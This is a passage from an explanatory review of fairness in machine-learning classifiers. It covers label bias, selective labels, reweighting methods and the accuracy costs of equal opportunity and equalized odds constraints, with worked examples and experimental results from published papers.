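| 50 positives recorded as negative, including all 20 whom the classifier rejects | 1.00 | 0.27 |
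| 50 positives recorded as negative, all of whom the classifier accepts | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50 random negatives recorded as positive | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The third row could arise if a manager overlooks good employees with unconventional careers and the classifier rejects the same people because it relies on the same features. Group B's true positive rate then appears perfect. If the developer lowered this apparent rate to group A's 0.8 by rejecting a fifth of group B's accepted applicants at random, group B's actual true positive rate would fall to 0.64.

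The last row reverses the original result, since the false positive rate survives and the true positive rate does not. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula for errors that depend only on the group and the true label. Within each group,

measured TPR = P(Y = 1 | recorded as 1) × TPR + P(Y = 0 | recorded as 1) × FPR

In the last row, a third of the recorded positives are really negatives, so the measured rate is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.57. Crime data can contain this kind of error. If the positive label means someone did not reoffend, a person who reoffends without being caught is recorded as a positive.

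### Recovering the best classifier from biased data

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, showed that an equal opportunity constraint can make a classifier more accurate when the training labels are biased. In their model, group A's data are correct, and group B makes up a share r of the population. The most accurate classifier, h*, accepts the same share of each group. Each person's true label differs from the prediction of h* with probability η, which is below 1/2 and the same for everyone. The groups therefore have equal base rates. Bias affects group B's data in two steps:

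1. Each positive stays in the data with probability β_pos, and each negative with probability β_neg.
2. Each remaining positive is recorded as a negative with probability ν.

Suppose there are 1,500 people in group A and 500 in group B, h* accepts half of each group, and η = 0.2. No one is missing from the data, but half of group B's positives are recorded as negative (ν = 0.5).

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | Recorded as 1 | Recorded as 0 |
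|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, accepted by h* | 600 | 150 | 600 | 150 |
| Group A, rejected by h* | 150 | 600 | 150 | 600 |
| Group B, accepted by h* | 200 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Group B, rejected by h* | 50 | 200 | 25 | 225 |

In both of group B's rows, recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives, so an unconstrained learner rejects everyone in group B. Equal opportunity allows this only if the learner also rejects everyone in group A, which adds too many mistakes. The classifier h* satisfies the constraint because it accepts 80% of the recorded positives in each group (600 of 750 and 100 of 125), and it makes fewer recorded mistakes than any other classifier that satisfies it.

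| Rule chosen using the recorded labels | Recorded mistakes | True mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 425 | 550 |
| Equal opportunity (h*) | 475 | 400 |
| Equalized odds | 625 | 550 |

Equalized odds rules out h* because h*'s measured false positive rate is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The best rule that satisfies the constraint on the recorded labels accepts extra negatives in group A and makes as many mistakes on the true labels as the rule chosen without the constraint.

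Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, training under equal opportunity recovers h* if both of these conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_pos(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_neg] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_neg − ηβ_pos(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The top condition means that h* makes fewer recorded mistakes than a classifier that rejects everyone, and the bottom condition means that it makes fewer than one that accepts everyone. These two comparisons are enough because Blum and Stangl show that any classifier that satisfies the constraint can be changed, without adding recorded mistakes, until it differs from h* in only one direction and by the same amount in both groups. The changed classifier lies on a straight line between h* and one of the two constant classifiers, so the fewest recorded mistakes are at one end of that line.

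In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.40 and 0.65. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, the conditions hold no matter how severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain.

### When recovery fails

If group B is large and its labels are very biased, group A can no longer outweigh the errors. With r = 0.5, η = 0.2, ν = 0.9 and no missing people, the left-hand side of the top condition is −0.12. Among classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity, the one with the fewest mistakes on the recorded labels then rejects everyone.

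The assumption of equal base rates matters just as much. Suppose η is still 0.2, but the most accurate classifier accepts half of group A and only a quarter of group B. Even on correct labels, its true positive rates are 0.80 for A and 0.57 for B, so it violates equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to crimes for which groups offend at similar rates and are arrested at very different rates.

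Recovery can also fail when the mislabelling depends on features, because h* may then violate equal opportunity on the recorded labels.

The other criteria tolerate different kinds of bias. If people are missing at random within each combination of group and label, but the remaining labels are correct, both error rates are unaffected, and equalized odds recovers h* under the same conditions as equal opportunity. Demographic parity can fail here because the missing people change each group's acceptance rate. For example, if h* is perfect and accepts half of each group, and half of group B's positives are missing, h* accepts only a third of the people who remain in group B but still half of group A.

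In Blum and Stangl's model, mislabelling does not change who is in the data or whom h* accepts, so h* still accepts an equal share of each group. Their description of demographic parity as inadequate when labels are wrong therefore does not follow from the model. Sharma and Deshpande later derived exact conditions for demographic parity. With mislabelling alone, these conditions reduce to the one for equal opportunity, 1 − 2η > 2r(1 − η)ν.

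### Extending the theorem

Sharma and Deshpande prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also let the chance that a true label differs from h* vary from person to person, up to a maximum δ below 1/2. The same conditions, with δ in place of η, are then sufficient for recovery.

This version must assume that h* satisfies equal opportunity on the true labels, though the paper treats this as a consequence of the set-up. Suppose h* accepts half of each group, and the true labels differ from its predictions 10% of the time in group A and 30% of the time in group B. Both base rates are 0.5, but the true positive rates are 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B.

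Another of their theorems covers any family of classifiers, such as linear models, and any data distribution. The most accurate classifier in the family must satisfy equal opportunity and be robust, meaning that it stays the most accurate after certain small changes to people's chances of having Y = 1, whose size is limited by a number ε. With mislabelling alone, the theorem's conditions simplify to ν ≤ ε/r. If ε = 0.05 and group B is a fifth of the population, equal opportunity can correct for mislabelling of up to a quarter of group B's positives. Checking the robustness condition directly would require the true distribution, which the developer does not have.

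### Accuracy on biased labels

In the example with 2,000 people, an analyst who uses the recorded labels would find that equal opportunity raises the error rate from 21.25% to 23.75%. Measured on the true labels, equal opportunity lowers the error rate from 27.5% to 20%. The theorems about unavoidable losses of accuracy assume correct labels, so they do not apply to such comparisons.

In *How to be fair?* (2024), Favier, Calders and colleagues argue that the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false if the data used to measure both are biased. They describe experiments in which Wick and colleagues created synthetic data that satisfied demographic parity, added label and selection bias, and trained classifiers on the biased data. Classifiers trained with a fairness intervention were more accurate on the original data than those trained without one. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs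 via Pre-processing* (2025) reports that Wick and colleagues found that fairness and accuracy rose together when they tested against simulated fair labels.

These experiments depend on knowing what the unbiased data look like. A developer who sees measured accuracy fall on real data cannot assume that true accuracy has risen, because the recorded labels may be correct. Favier and colleagues also point out that correcting label bias requires changing the labels of the right people, which matters because a constraint can produce the right rates without selecting the right individuals.

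### Correcting the training weights

A developer can instead give more weight to examples with the label that bias has made too rare. Blum and Stangl multiply the weight of group B's recorded positives by a factor that makes the weighted share of positives equal in both groups. In the example, half of group A but only 125 of the 500 people in group B are recorded as positive, so the factor is 3. After reweighting, recorded positives outweigh negatives by 300 to 150 among the people in group B whom h* accepts, and negatives outweigh positives by 225 to 75 among those it rejects. A learner with no fairness constraint therefore recovers h*.

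This correction can fail when some people are missing from the data and others are mislabelled. Suppose h* is perfect and group B originally has 200 positives and 600 negatives. If two thirds of the negatives are missing and half of the positives have the wrong label, the data contain 100 recorded positives and 300 recorded negatives. The recorded base rate is still 25%, as in group A, so the correction changes nothing. But half of the people h* accepts in group B are now recorded as negatives, and slightly more mislabelling would lead the learner to reject everyone in the group. Equal opportunity still recovers h* in this case.

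Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive weights from a different model of bias. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion, and that whoever assigned the recorded labels tried to be accurate but was biased. In their formal model, the recorded label probabilities are as close to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence as a fixed amount of bias allows.

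For demographic parity, this means that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group, so reweighting can reverse it without changing any labels. The method starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Train a classifier and measure how far it is from satisfying the criterion.
2. Adjust a coefficient λ for each group, raising it if the group's rate is too low.
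3. Give the group's recorded positives a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its recorded negatives a weight of 1/(1 + e^λ).

For example, if λ = log 3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right coefficients, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, although the weights also change how common each combination of features is.

Random mislabelling does not fit this model. In the example with 2,000 people, it lowers the chance of a positive label from 0.8 to 0.4 for people in group B whom h* accepts, which divides the odds by 6. For those whom h* rejects, it lowers the chance from 0.2 to 0.1, which divides the odds by 2.25. No single factor reverses both changes, but multiplying the odds by 3 puts each chance on the correct side of 1/2.

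Equal opportunity and equalized odds create another difficulty because their constraints depend on the unknown true labels. Jiang and Nachum approximate them with weights that depend only on the group and the recorded label. For equalized odds, they use separate coefficients for recorded positives and negatives.

They tested the method against true labels on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true share of 2s.

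| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true labels | 97.85% |
| Reweighting | 96.16% |
| In-training constraint | 94.05% |
| Post-processing | 89.79% |
| No constraint | 88.18% |

Reweighting removed most of the damage, but Jiang and Nachum knew the correct share in advance. The constraint also resembled demographic parity, so the test gives no direct evidence about equal opportunity or equalized odds.

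### How much label bias matters

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how label bias affects models trained without a fairness constraint. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, but tested the models on the original labels. In another experiment, they removed some of the group's training examples instead. The table gives the gap in true positive rates for three of their eight combinations of data set and protected attribute.

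| Data | No added bias | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled | 80% of the group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Folktables (employment), by ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Mislabelling did much more harm than removing examples, except on Folktables. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the exception to how well the features predict the group. On Adult and the X-rays, a model can infer someone's sex almost perfectly and so learn to reject women specifically. On Folktables, the features contain much less information about ethnicity, so the bias affects both groups' predictions.

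With 20% of positives mislabelled, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight cases. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for excluding the group. But they suggest that collecting more records for a small group may not help if the new labels have the same bias.

The pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that models are robust to random label noise but sensitive to systematic bias, even at modest scales.

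### Estimating the errors

Recorded data alone cannot show whether the labels are biased. In the original example, the records for group B contain 50 positives and 150 negatives, with a measured true positive rate of 0.8 and a measured false positive rate of 0.33. A lender would see the same numbers if every label were correct and group B had a lower base rate and a higher false positive rate. Blum and Stangl can infer ν by comparing the groups only because they assume equal base rates.

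A more direct approach is to check some of the labels. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), developers write down how they think the bias arose. They set the parameters of this description from their own knowledge or estimate them from a small subset of the data that has both biased and unbiased labels.

Suppose the lender in the original example checks 60 of group B's recorded negatives and finds that 20 are really positives. If the errors are random, the measured false positive rate is a weighted average:

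0.33 = 2/3 × FPR + 1/3 × 0.8

The corrected false positive rate is therefore 0.1. But with 60 checks, the estimated share of 1/3 has a standard error of about 0.06. Changing the share by one standard error either way gives a corrected rate of 0.03 or 0.16.

If label errors depend on features, a single error rate for each group is not enough. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes its own correction method, cites earlier work that uses an "alignment set" to learn the pattern of the errors.

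### Labels that exist only for accepted people

Labels can also be missing because of past decisions, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A lender has to make a loan to learn whether the borrower repays it, and a court has to release a defendant to learn whether they fail to appear.

Missing labels make the current decision rule impossible to check directly. In the original example, the lender would have labels for the 80 repayers and 10 defaulters it accepted, and none for the 110 people it rejected. Everyone with a label was accepted, so the measured true and false positive rates are both 1. The same is true in every group, so both criteria appear to hold exactly. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap is always zero when measured this way.

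Because 110 labels are missing, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 80/190, or 0.42, if all of those people would repay, to 1 if none would. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can be learned from such data about the best achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy.

Testing a new classifier on people whom an earlier rule accepted can also mislead a lender. Suppose each group has 100 repayers, 50 with high scores and 50 with low scores, and the new classifier accepts only those with high scores. Its true positive rate is 0.5 in both groups. The old rule accepted all of group A's repayers, but in group B it accepted the 50 with high scores and only 10 of those with low scores. Among the repayers the old rule accepted, the new classifier's true positive rate is 50/100 = 0.5 in group A and 50/60 = 0.83 in group B.

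The classifier appears to favour group B because the old rule removed most of that group's low-scoring repayers from the data. If the lender equalized the measured rates by rejecting 40% of group B's high-scoring applicants at random, the group's true rate would fall to 0.3.

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) calls the gap that remains after such an adjustment "residual unfairness". The paper proves that if the old rule screened one group more harshly, and the screening distorted that group's scores more over the relevant range of thresholds, then the adjustment harms that group.

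They also studied police stops in New York, where the data show whether someone had a weapon only if the police stopped them. They trained a model to choose whom to stop and adjusted it for equal opportunity, so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the data. They then estimated the rates for the city's whole population:

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted |
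|---|---|
| White | 11% |
| Black | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% |
| Other | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 20% |

These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people the police stopped resemble everyone else on the model's other features. This is a strong assumption because those features include the reasons for suspicion.

If the lender kept the applications it rejected, it can correct the measured rates by weighting each labelled person by the inverse of their chance of acceptance under the old rule. Suppose the old rule accepted everyone with a high score and a fifth of the people in group B with low scores. Each labelled low-scoring person in group B then counts as five people, which gives the correct true positive rate of 50/(50 + 5 × 10) = 0.5.

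Reweighting works only if, among people with the same features and group, acceptance was unrelated to repayment. This could be false if a loan officer relied on information outside the records, or if good applicants took loans elsewhere. If the old rule accepted no one in group B with a low score, there would be no one in that category to reweight.

Another option is to predict the missing labels. Suppose that of the 110 people the lender rejected in the original example, 20 would repay but a model predicts that 40 would. The measured true positive rate becomes 80/(80 + 40) = 0.67 instead of 0.8. If the model predicts that none would repay, the rate is 1. A model that underestimates how many rejected people would repay therefore makes the lender's true positive rate look higher than it is.

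Valdrighi and colleagues derive limits on this distortion and use them in a learning algorithm that sometimes accepts people to find out their labels. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm was about as fair and effective as one that could see every true label. A real lender using it would have to tolerate some extra defaults on the loans made to find out labels.

### Choosing the target

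Hardt and colleagues advise developers to choose reliable target variables. They warn that the target may be measured in a biased way, and that defining and collecting a reliable target requires knowledge of the field.

Favier and colleagues cite a widely used US healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Because the health system had historically spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, black patients were sicker on average than white patients at the same predicted level of risk. If high cost is the positive label, a very sick patient whose care cost little counts as a negative, so an equal opportunity constraint based on cost leaves out the patients whom the algorithm fails. A direct measure of health would label them as positives.

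## How much accuracy was lost in experiments

When researchers enforced equalized odds on real data, accuracy usually fell by less than three percentage points. A few losses were much larger, and some of the smallest losses came from models that had low accuracy to begin with.

### Small losses on familiar data

Agarwal and colleagues tested their reductions method in 2018 on four data sets:

- Adult, with 48,842 people, where the task is to predict an income above $50,000 and the groups are men and women
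- COMPAS, with 7,918 black and white defendants
- a US law school study, with 20,649 black and white students, where the task is to predict who passes the bar exam
- the Dutch census, with 60,420 people, where the task is to predict who has a prestigious occupation and the groups are men and women.

The experiments used logistic regressions and boosted decision trees, trained on 75% of each data set and tested on the rest. Every method could use the protected attribute. Almost all methods removed most of the disparity with little effect on accuracy, under both demographic parity and equalized odds. The exception was the Dutch census data, which had the largest relative increase in error, and the paper doesn't explain why. Post-processing left disparities that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the reductions method at a similar disparity.

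The paper shows these results only as graphs. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) reports numbers for the same algorithm. It extends the algorithm to more than two classes, but with two classes and equalized odds, the extended version is identical to the original. The researchers used logistic regression with a tolerance of 0.05. They trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth, and did this ten times. The gap in the table is their measure of how much a classifier violates equal opportunity.

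| Data | People | Accuracy of best constant | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, equalized odds | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 30,940 | 75.7% | 83.6% | 82.2% | 0.140, 0.042 |
| COMPAS, by race | 6,167 | 54.4% | 67.5% | 66.7% | 0.102, 0.032 |
| German credit, by sex | 1,000 | 70.0% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 0.181, 0.139 |

On Adult, equalized odds lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, from 83.6%. A classifier that rejected everyone would be right 75.7% of the time, so the constraint removed about 18% of the model's 7.9-point gain over that baseline. On COMPAS, the corresponding share is 6%.

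The German credit result is too noisy to interpret. Each test set had 100 people, and the gap varied between test sets with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.16, several times the improvement of 0.04.

Demographic parity lowered accuracy on Adult slightly more, by 1.9 points, and nearly doubled the equal opportunity gap, from 0.140 to 0.269. A developer who enforces one criterion therefore can't assume the other will improve.

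### Models with little accuracy to lose

Boubekraoui and colleagues also tested seven data sets with more than two classes. Here the gap is the largest difference between groups, within any one true class, in the share of cases the model classifies correctly.

| Data and groups | Accuracy of best constant | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, equalized odds | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
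| Contraceptive method, by religion | 42.7% | 60.6% | 60.5% | 0.217, 0.154 |
| Crime rates of US communities, by race | 23.8% | 47.4% | 44.7% | 0.519, 0.393 |
| Drug use, by race | 52.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% | 0.359, 0.324 |
| Law school admission score, by sex | 41.6% | 66.6% | 68.8% | 0.105, 0.078 |
| Obesity, by age | 23.5% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 0.573, 0.368 |
| Severity of Parkinson's disease, by age | 44.6% | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.352, 0.156 |
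| Wine quality, by type of wine | 45.3% | 45.4% | 46.4% | 0.155, 0.058 |

Accuracy rose on four data sets and fell on three. On the wine and Parkinson's data sets, where the results look best, the unconstrained model was hardly better than a constant predictor. The gap on both fell by more than half, with no loss of accuracy. A constant predictor satisfies equalized odds, so a model close to one can satisfy the criterion while losing almost no accuracy.

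The remaining gaps are also large. On the crime data, the gap was still 0.393 after training with a tolerance of 0.05. The tolerance applies only to the training data, and each test set had only about 200 communities, or about 20 for each combination of group and class. Accuracy might have fallen further if the constraint had held on the test data.

The law school result needs a different explanation, because that model was 25 points more accurate than a constant prediction and still gained 2.2 points under the constraint. A constraint cannot improve on the most accurate classifier, so the unconstrained model must not have been the most accurate one possible. Boubekraoui and colleagues trained it as a single logistic regression with default settings, whereas the reductions method trains several models and mixes them. Some of the gain could come from the extra models rather than the fairness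 constraint.

### Comparing methods by undoing the constraint

By 2023, hundreds of papers had reported improvements on the post-processing method of Hardt, Price and Srebro. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that two mistakes had distorted such comparisons, and they designed a large comparison to address them. The new method often had a better underlying model, and researchers often allowed it a small gap in error rates between groups while holding post-processing to exact equality.

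Their remedy, which they call unprocessing, takes any trained model, fair or not, and chooses the threshold for each group that minimises the error rate, with no fairness constraint. In the earlier example with 2,000 people and three score levels, the equalized odds rule made 510 mistakes. Because the scores are still available, choosing the best threshold for each group reduces that to 385. Unprocessing requires the scores, because if the lender had kept only the final yes-or-no decisions, no adjustment by group could get below 510 mistakes.

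Suppose another lender trains a model with a built-in constraint, and it makes 470 mistakes on the same people with a gap of 0.05. That is 40 fewer than post-processing the original lender's model. If unprocessing the new model brings it down to 340 mistakes, its scores were already better than the original lender's, so the constraint may not explain the difference. A fair test would post-process the new model's own scores to a gap of 0.05 and compare the number of mistakes with 470.

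Cruz and Hardt ran this kind of test on five tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment, and each had data on between 0.6 and 2.3 million people. Cruz and Hardt compared four racial groups and defined the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate, so their comparison tests equalized odds as well as equal opportunity.

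For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 methods. Four of the methods were ordinary learning algorithms, and the other 16 combined such algorithms with five fairness techniques, including both versions of the reductions approach. Further runs with two racial groups and with data on medical spending brought the total to 11,000 models. The procedure for each task was as follows:

1. Unprocess all 1,000 models on validation data.
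2. Pick the model that is then the most accurate, without regard to fairness.
3. Post-process that model's scores for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

Post-processing this one model with group thresholds matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at the same gap, up to statistical uncertainty. Among the other methods, reductions and a constrained form of boosted trees did best, and methods that alter the training data did poorly. The main reductions method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

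Some constrained models were more accurate on the test data than the unconstrained boosted trees, much as in the law school result. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may explain this. Under their procedure, such a model is not evidence against post-processing, because they can unprocess it and then apply post-processing to its better scores.

The method that loses the least accuracy may still lose a lot. Hardt and colleagues' theorem predicts Cruz and Hardt's finding if boosted trees produce nearly Bayes-optimal scores on large tables. Cases like Woodworth and colleagues' examples, in which post-processing does much worse than training with a constraint, did not arise in these data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where scores may be further from optimal. Their post-processing also needs each person's race at prediction time, so the result is of little use to a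 lender who is not allowed to use race.

Boubekraoui and colleagues got very different results with a multi-class form of post-processing. On the contraceptive data, its accuracy was 38.4%, lower than a classifier could get by predicting the same class for everyone, and the gap rose from 0.217 to 0.687. Such a classifier would also satisfy equalized odds, so the constraint itself is unlikely to explain the low accuracy. Poor estimates from small cells or a problem with the implementation seem more likely.

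### The price of a tight tolerance

Chen and colleagues tested their bias-score rule, which does not need the group at prediction time, on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces. A neural network predicted one of three attributes that annotators had recorded for each face. Chen and colleagues limited the equalized odds gap on validation data to 10, 5 or 1 percentage points. The table gives accuracy on the test data, with the gap in brackets, both in per cent and averaged over three runs. The last column shows results for the method of Hardt and colleagues.

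| Attribute and groups | No constraint | Limit of 10 | Limit of 5 | Limit of 1 | Hardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, by sex | 81.9 (23.8) | 80.9 (6.7) | 80.1 (2.2) | 79.3 (4.0) | 71.7 (3.8) |
| Attractive, by age | 82.0 (24.7) | 79.7 (10.9) | 78.2 (6.6) | 76.9 (2.0) | 71.4 (3.4) |
| Big nose, by sex | 84.1 (44.9) | 83.5 (8.4) | 83.3 (4.3) | 83.2 (1.7) | 78.2 (0.5) |
| Big nose, by age | 84.5 (21.0) | 84.3 (10.6) | 84.2 (4.1) | 83.6 (2.4) | 80.1 (1.3) |
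| Bags under eyes, by sex | 85.2 (19.0) | 85.0 (8.2) | 84.7 (5.6) | 83.1 (1.7) | 80.2 (1.7) |
| Bags under eyes, by age | 85.6 (13.7) | 85.1 (9.5) | 85.1 (5.4) | 83.6 (1.8) | 81.7 (1.6) |

Closing the last part of a gap can lower accuracy the most. In predicting bags under the eyes, reducing the gap between the sexes from 19.0 to 8.2 points lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while reducing it from 5.6 to 1.7 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Two papers can therefore report very different losses on the same data if one allows a gap of 10 points and the other a gap of 1.

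The older method lost between 3.9 and 10.6 points of accuracy, and exact equality cannot account for all of that loss. Removing a gap of α adds at most α to the error rate, so a correction could make the classifier with 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 4.0 points exactly fair and keep at least 75.3%. The older method reached 71.7% with a similar gap. The rest of the loss must come from the scores it started with or from how the researchers applied it. Although the result seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, it is not evidence against post-processing in general, because the bias-score rule is itself a form of post-processing.

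Chen and colleagues' rule did comparatively badly on COMPAS. They attribute this to the small data set, since the rule has to estimate the probability of every combination of race and label from 3,166 training examples. Even if the 1,056 people in the test set had divided equally among the four combinations, with 264 in each, and the true positive rates had been 0.6, the standard error of the gap in true positive rates would have been about 0.04, so a test of that size can hardly distinguish a gap of 1 percentage point from a gap of 5.

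### Which predictions have to change

The size of the initial gap between groups is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost by closing it. In predicting whether a person has a big nose, closing almost all of a 45-point gap between the sexes lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. In predicting attractiveness, the gap between age groups was only slightly more than half as large, but closing most of it lowered accuracy by 5.1 points.

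A theorem in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) suggests why. For rules that set a threshold for each group, it implies that the accuracy loss depends on how many predictions the constraint reverses and how confident the model was in each. Each reversal adds |2η − 1| expected mistakes, where η is the person's probability of having Y = 1.

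In the example with 2,000 people, equal opportunity raises the number of mistakes from 385 to 483. The lender rejects about 87 more people in group A who each have a 69% chance of repaying, which adds an average of 0.38 mistakes per person. It also accepts 215 more people in group B who each have a 35% chance, which adds an average of 0.30. Together these changes account for the 98 extra mistakes. Closing even a large gap adds few mistakes if the people whose decisions change have close to a 50% chance of repaying, but closing a small gap can add many if the model is confident about nearly everyone.

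Unequal base rates can increase the loss of accuracy because they tend to put most of one group above a 50% chance of a positive label and most of the other below it. In Woodworth and colleagues' example with X and A, where the base rates were 90% and 10%, equalized odds reversed 260 of 1,000 predictions, and each reversal added an average of 0.38 mistakes. Base rates matter even more under demographic parity. On the crime data, Boubekraoui and colleagues' demographic parity constraint lowered accuracy by 13.1 points, compared with 2.7 for equalized odds.

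Sakata and Fukuchi used their theorem to design a neural network that lets a user adjust the trade-off between accuracy and fairness after training. It learns features that place people close to the thresholds of the fairest classifier, so that accuracy recovers quickly as the user relaxes the constraint. To change the permitted gap, the user only has to change the thresholds. On CelebA this took about 0.05 seconds, whereas retraining one rival method took more than an hour. Training the adjustable network took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as training the model for ordinary post-processing.

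Sakata and Fukuchi summarised each method's trade-off curve by the area it covers, where a larger area means more accuracy at each gap. Their method covered more area than ordinary post-processing on all four data sets. The improvement was clear on CelebA, from 0.73 to 0.82, but on Adult the increase from 0.79 to 0.80 was smaller than the variation between runs. These measurements all use demographic parity. The theorem also applies to equal opportunity, but they did not test that case, and they leave equalized odds to future work.

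### When only a fixed number of people can be chosen

Many public programmes have a fixed number of places, so the useful measure is precision (the share of people chosen who have Y = 1) rather than accuracy over the whole population. In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied such problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They ranked people by score and adjusted each group's cutoff to make the true positive rates more equal, which tests equal opportunity but not equalized odds. Disparities fell substantially, with a negligible loss of precision.

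Measuring accuracy only among the people chosen changes how much accuracy each adjustment loses. Suppose a programme has 500 places for the 2,000 people in the example. If it takes the people most likely to have Y = 1, it chooses all 400 with a high score in group A and 100 of the 235 with a high score in group B. About 430 of the 500 (86%) have Y = 1, but the true positive rates are 0.60 in group A and 0.23 in group B. To equalize the rates at 0.46, the programme takes 305 people from group A and 195 from group B, and the share of those chosen who have Y = 1 falls to 82%.

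Each swap replaces someone who has a 90% chance of being a correct choice with someone who has a 70% chance, so it loses 0.2 correct choices on average. If both had a 90% chance, the swap would lose nothing, although reversing a 90% prediction loses a lot when the measure is overall accuracy. Losses are therefore probably small when a programme has few places and each group has plenty of strong candidates. The finding may not hold for a lender who can accept any number of applicants.

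### Weaknesses of the standard data sets

Papers that name the same data set often use different versions of it. COMPAS has 7,918 people in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, 6,167 in Boubekraoui and colleagues' and 5,278 in Chen and colleagues'. One version has nine features and another has 399. Agarwal and colleagues compared black defendants with white ones, while Sakata and Fukuchi compared white defendants with everyone else. Such choices could easily produce a difference of one percentage point between two papers.

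The measures of unfairness differ too. Agarwal and colleagues report how far any group's rate is from the overall rate, which is smaller than the gap between two groups. Boubekraoui and colleagues measure equalized odds by averaging the signed gaps in true and false positive rates. If one group's true positive rate is 0.1 higher and its false positive rate is 0.1 lower, this measure is zero even though the classifier violates both conditions. Cruz and Hardt use a stricter measure, which with four groups is the largest of 12 differences. In a small sample, it would be well above zero even for a perfectly fair classifier.

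Several of the data sets have little to do with decisions about people. In the wine data, the protected attribute is the type of wine. In the crime data, each example is a community, not a person. The "Attractive" label in CelebA is an annotator's opinion, so no independent fact could make two people equally deserving of the prediction. Such data can show whether an algorithm works, but not how much accuracy a court or a lender would lose by using it.

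COMPAS and Adult describe people, but biased labels may distort the accuracy measured on them. The American Community Survey tasks have enough people to make most cells large. But in these tasks models predict survey answers, such as whether someone has a job, and no one's loan or release depended on the predictions.
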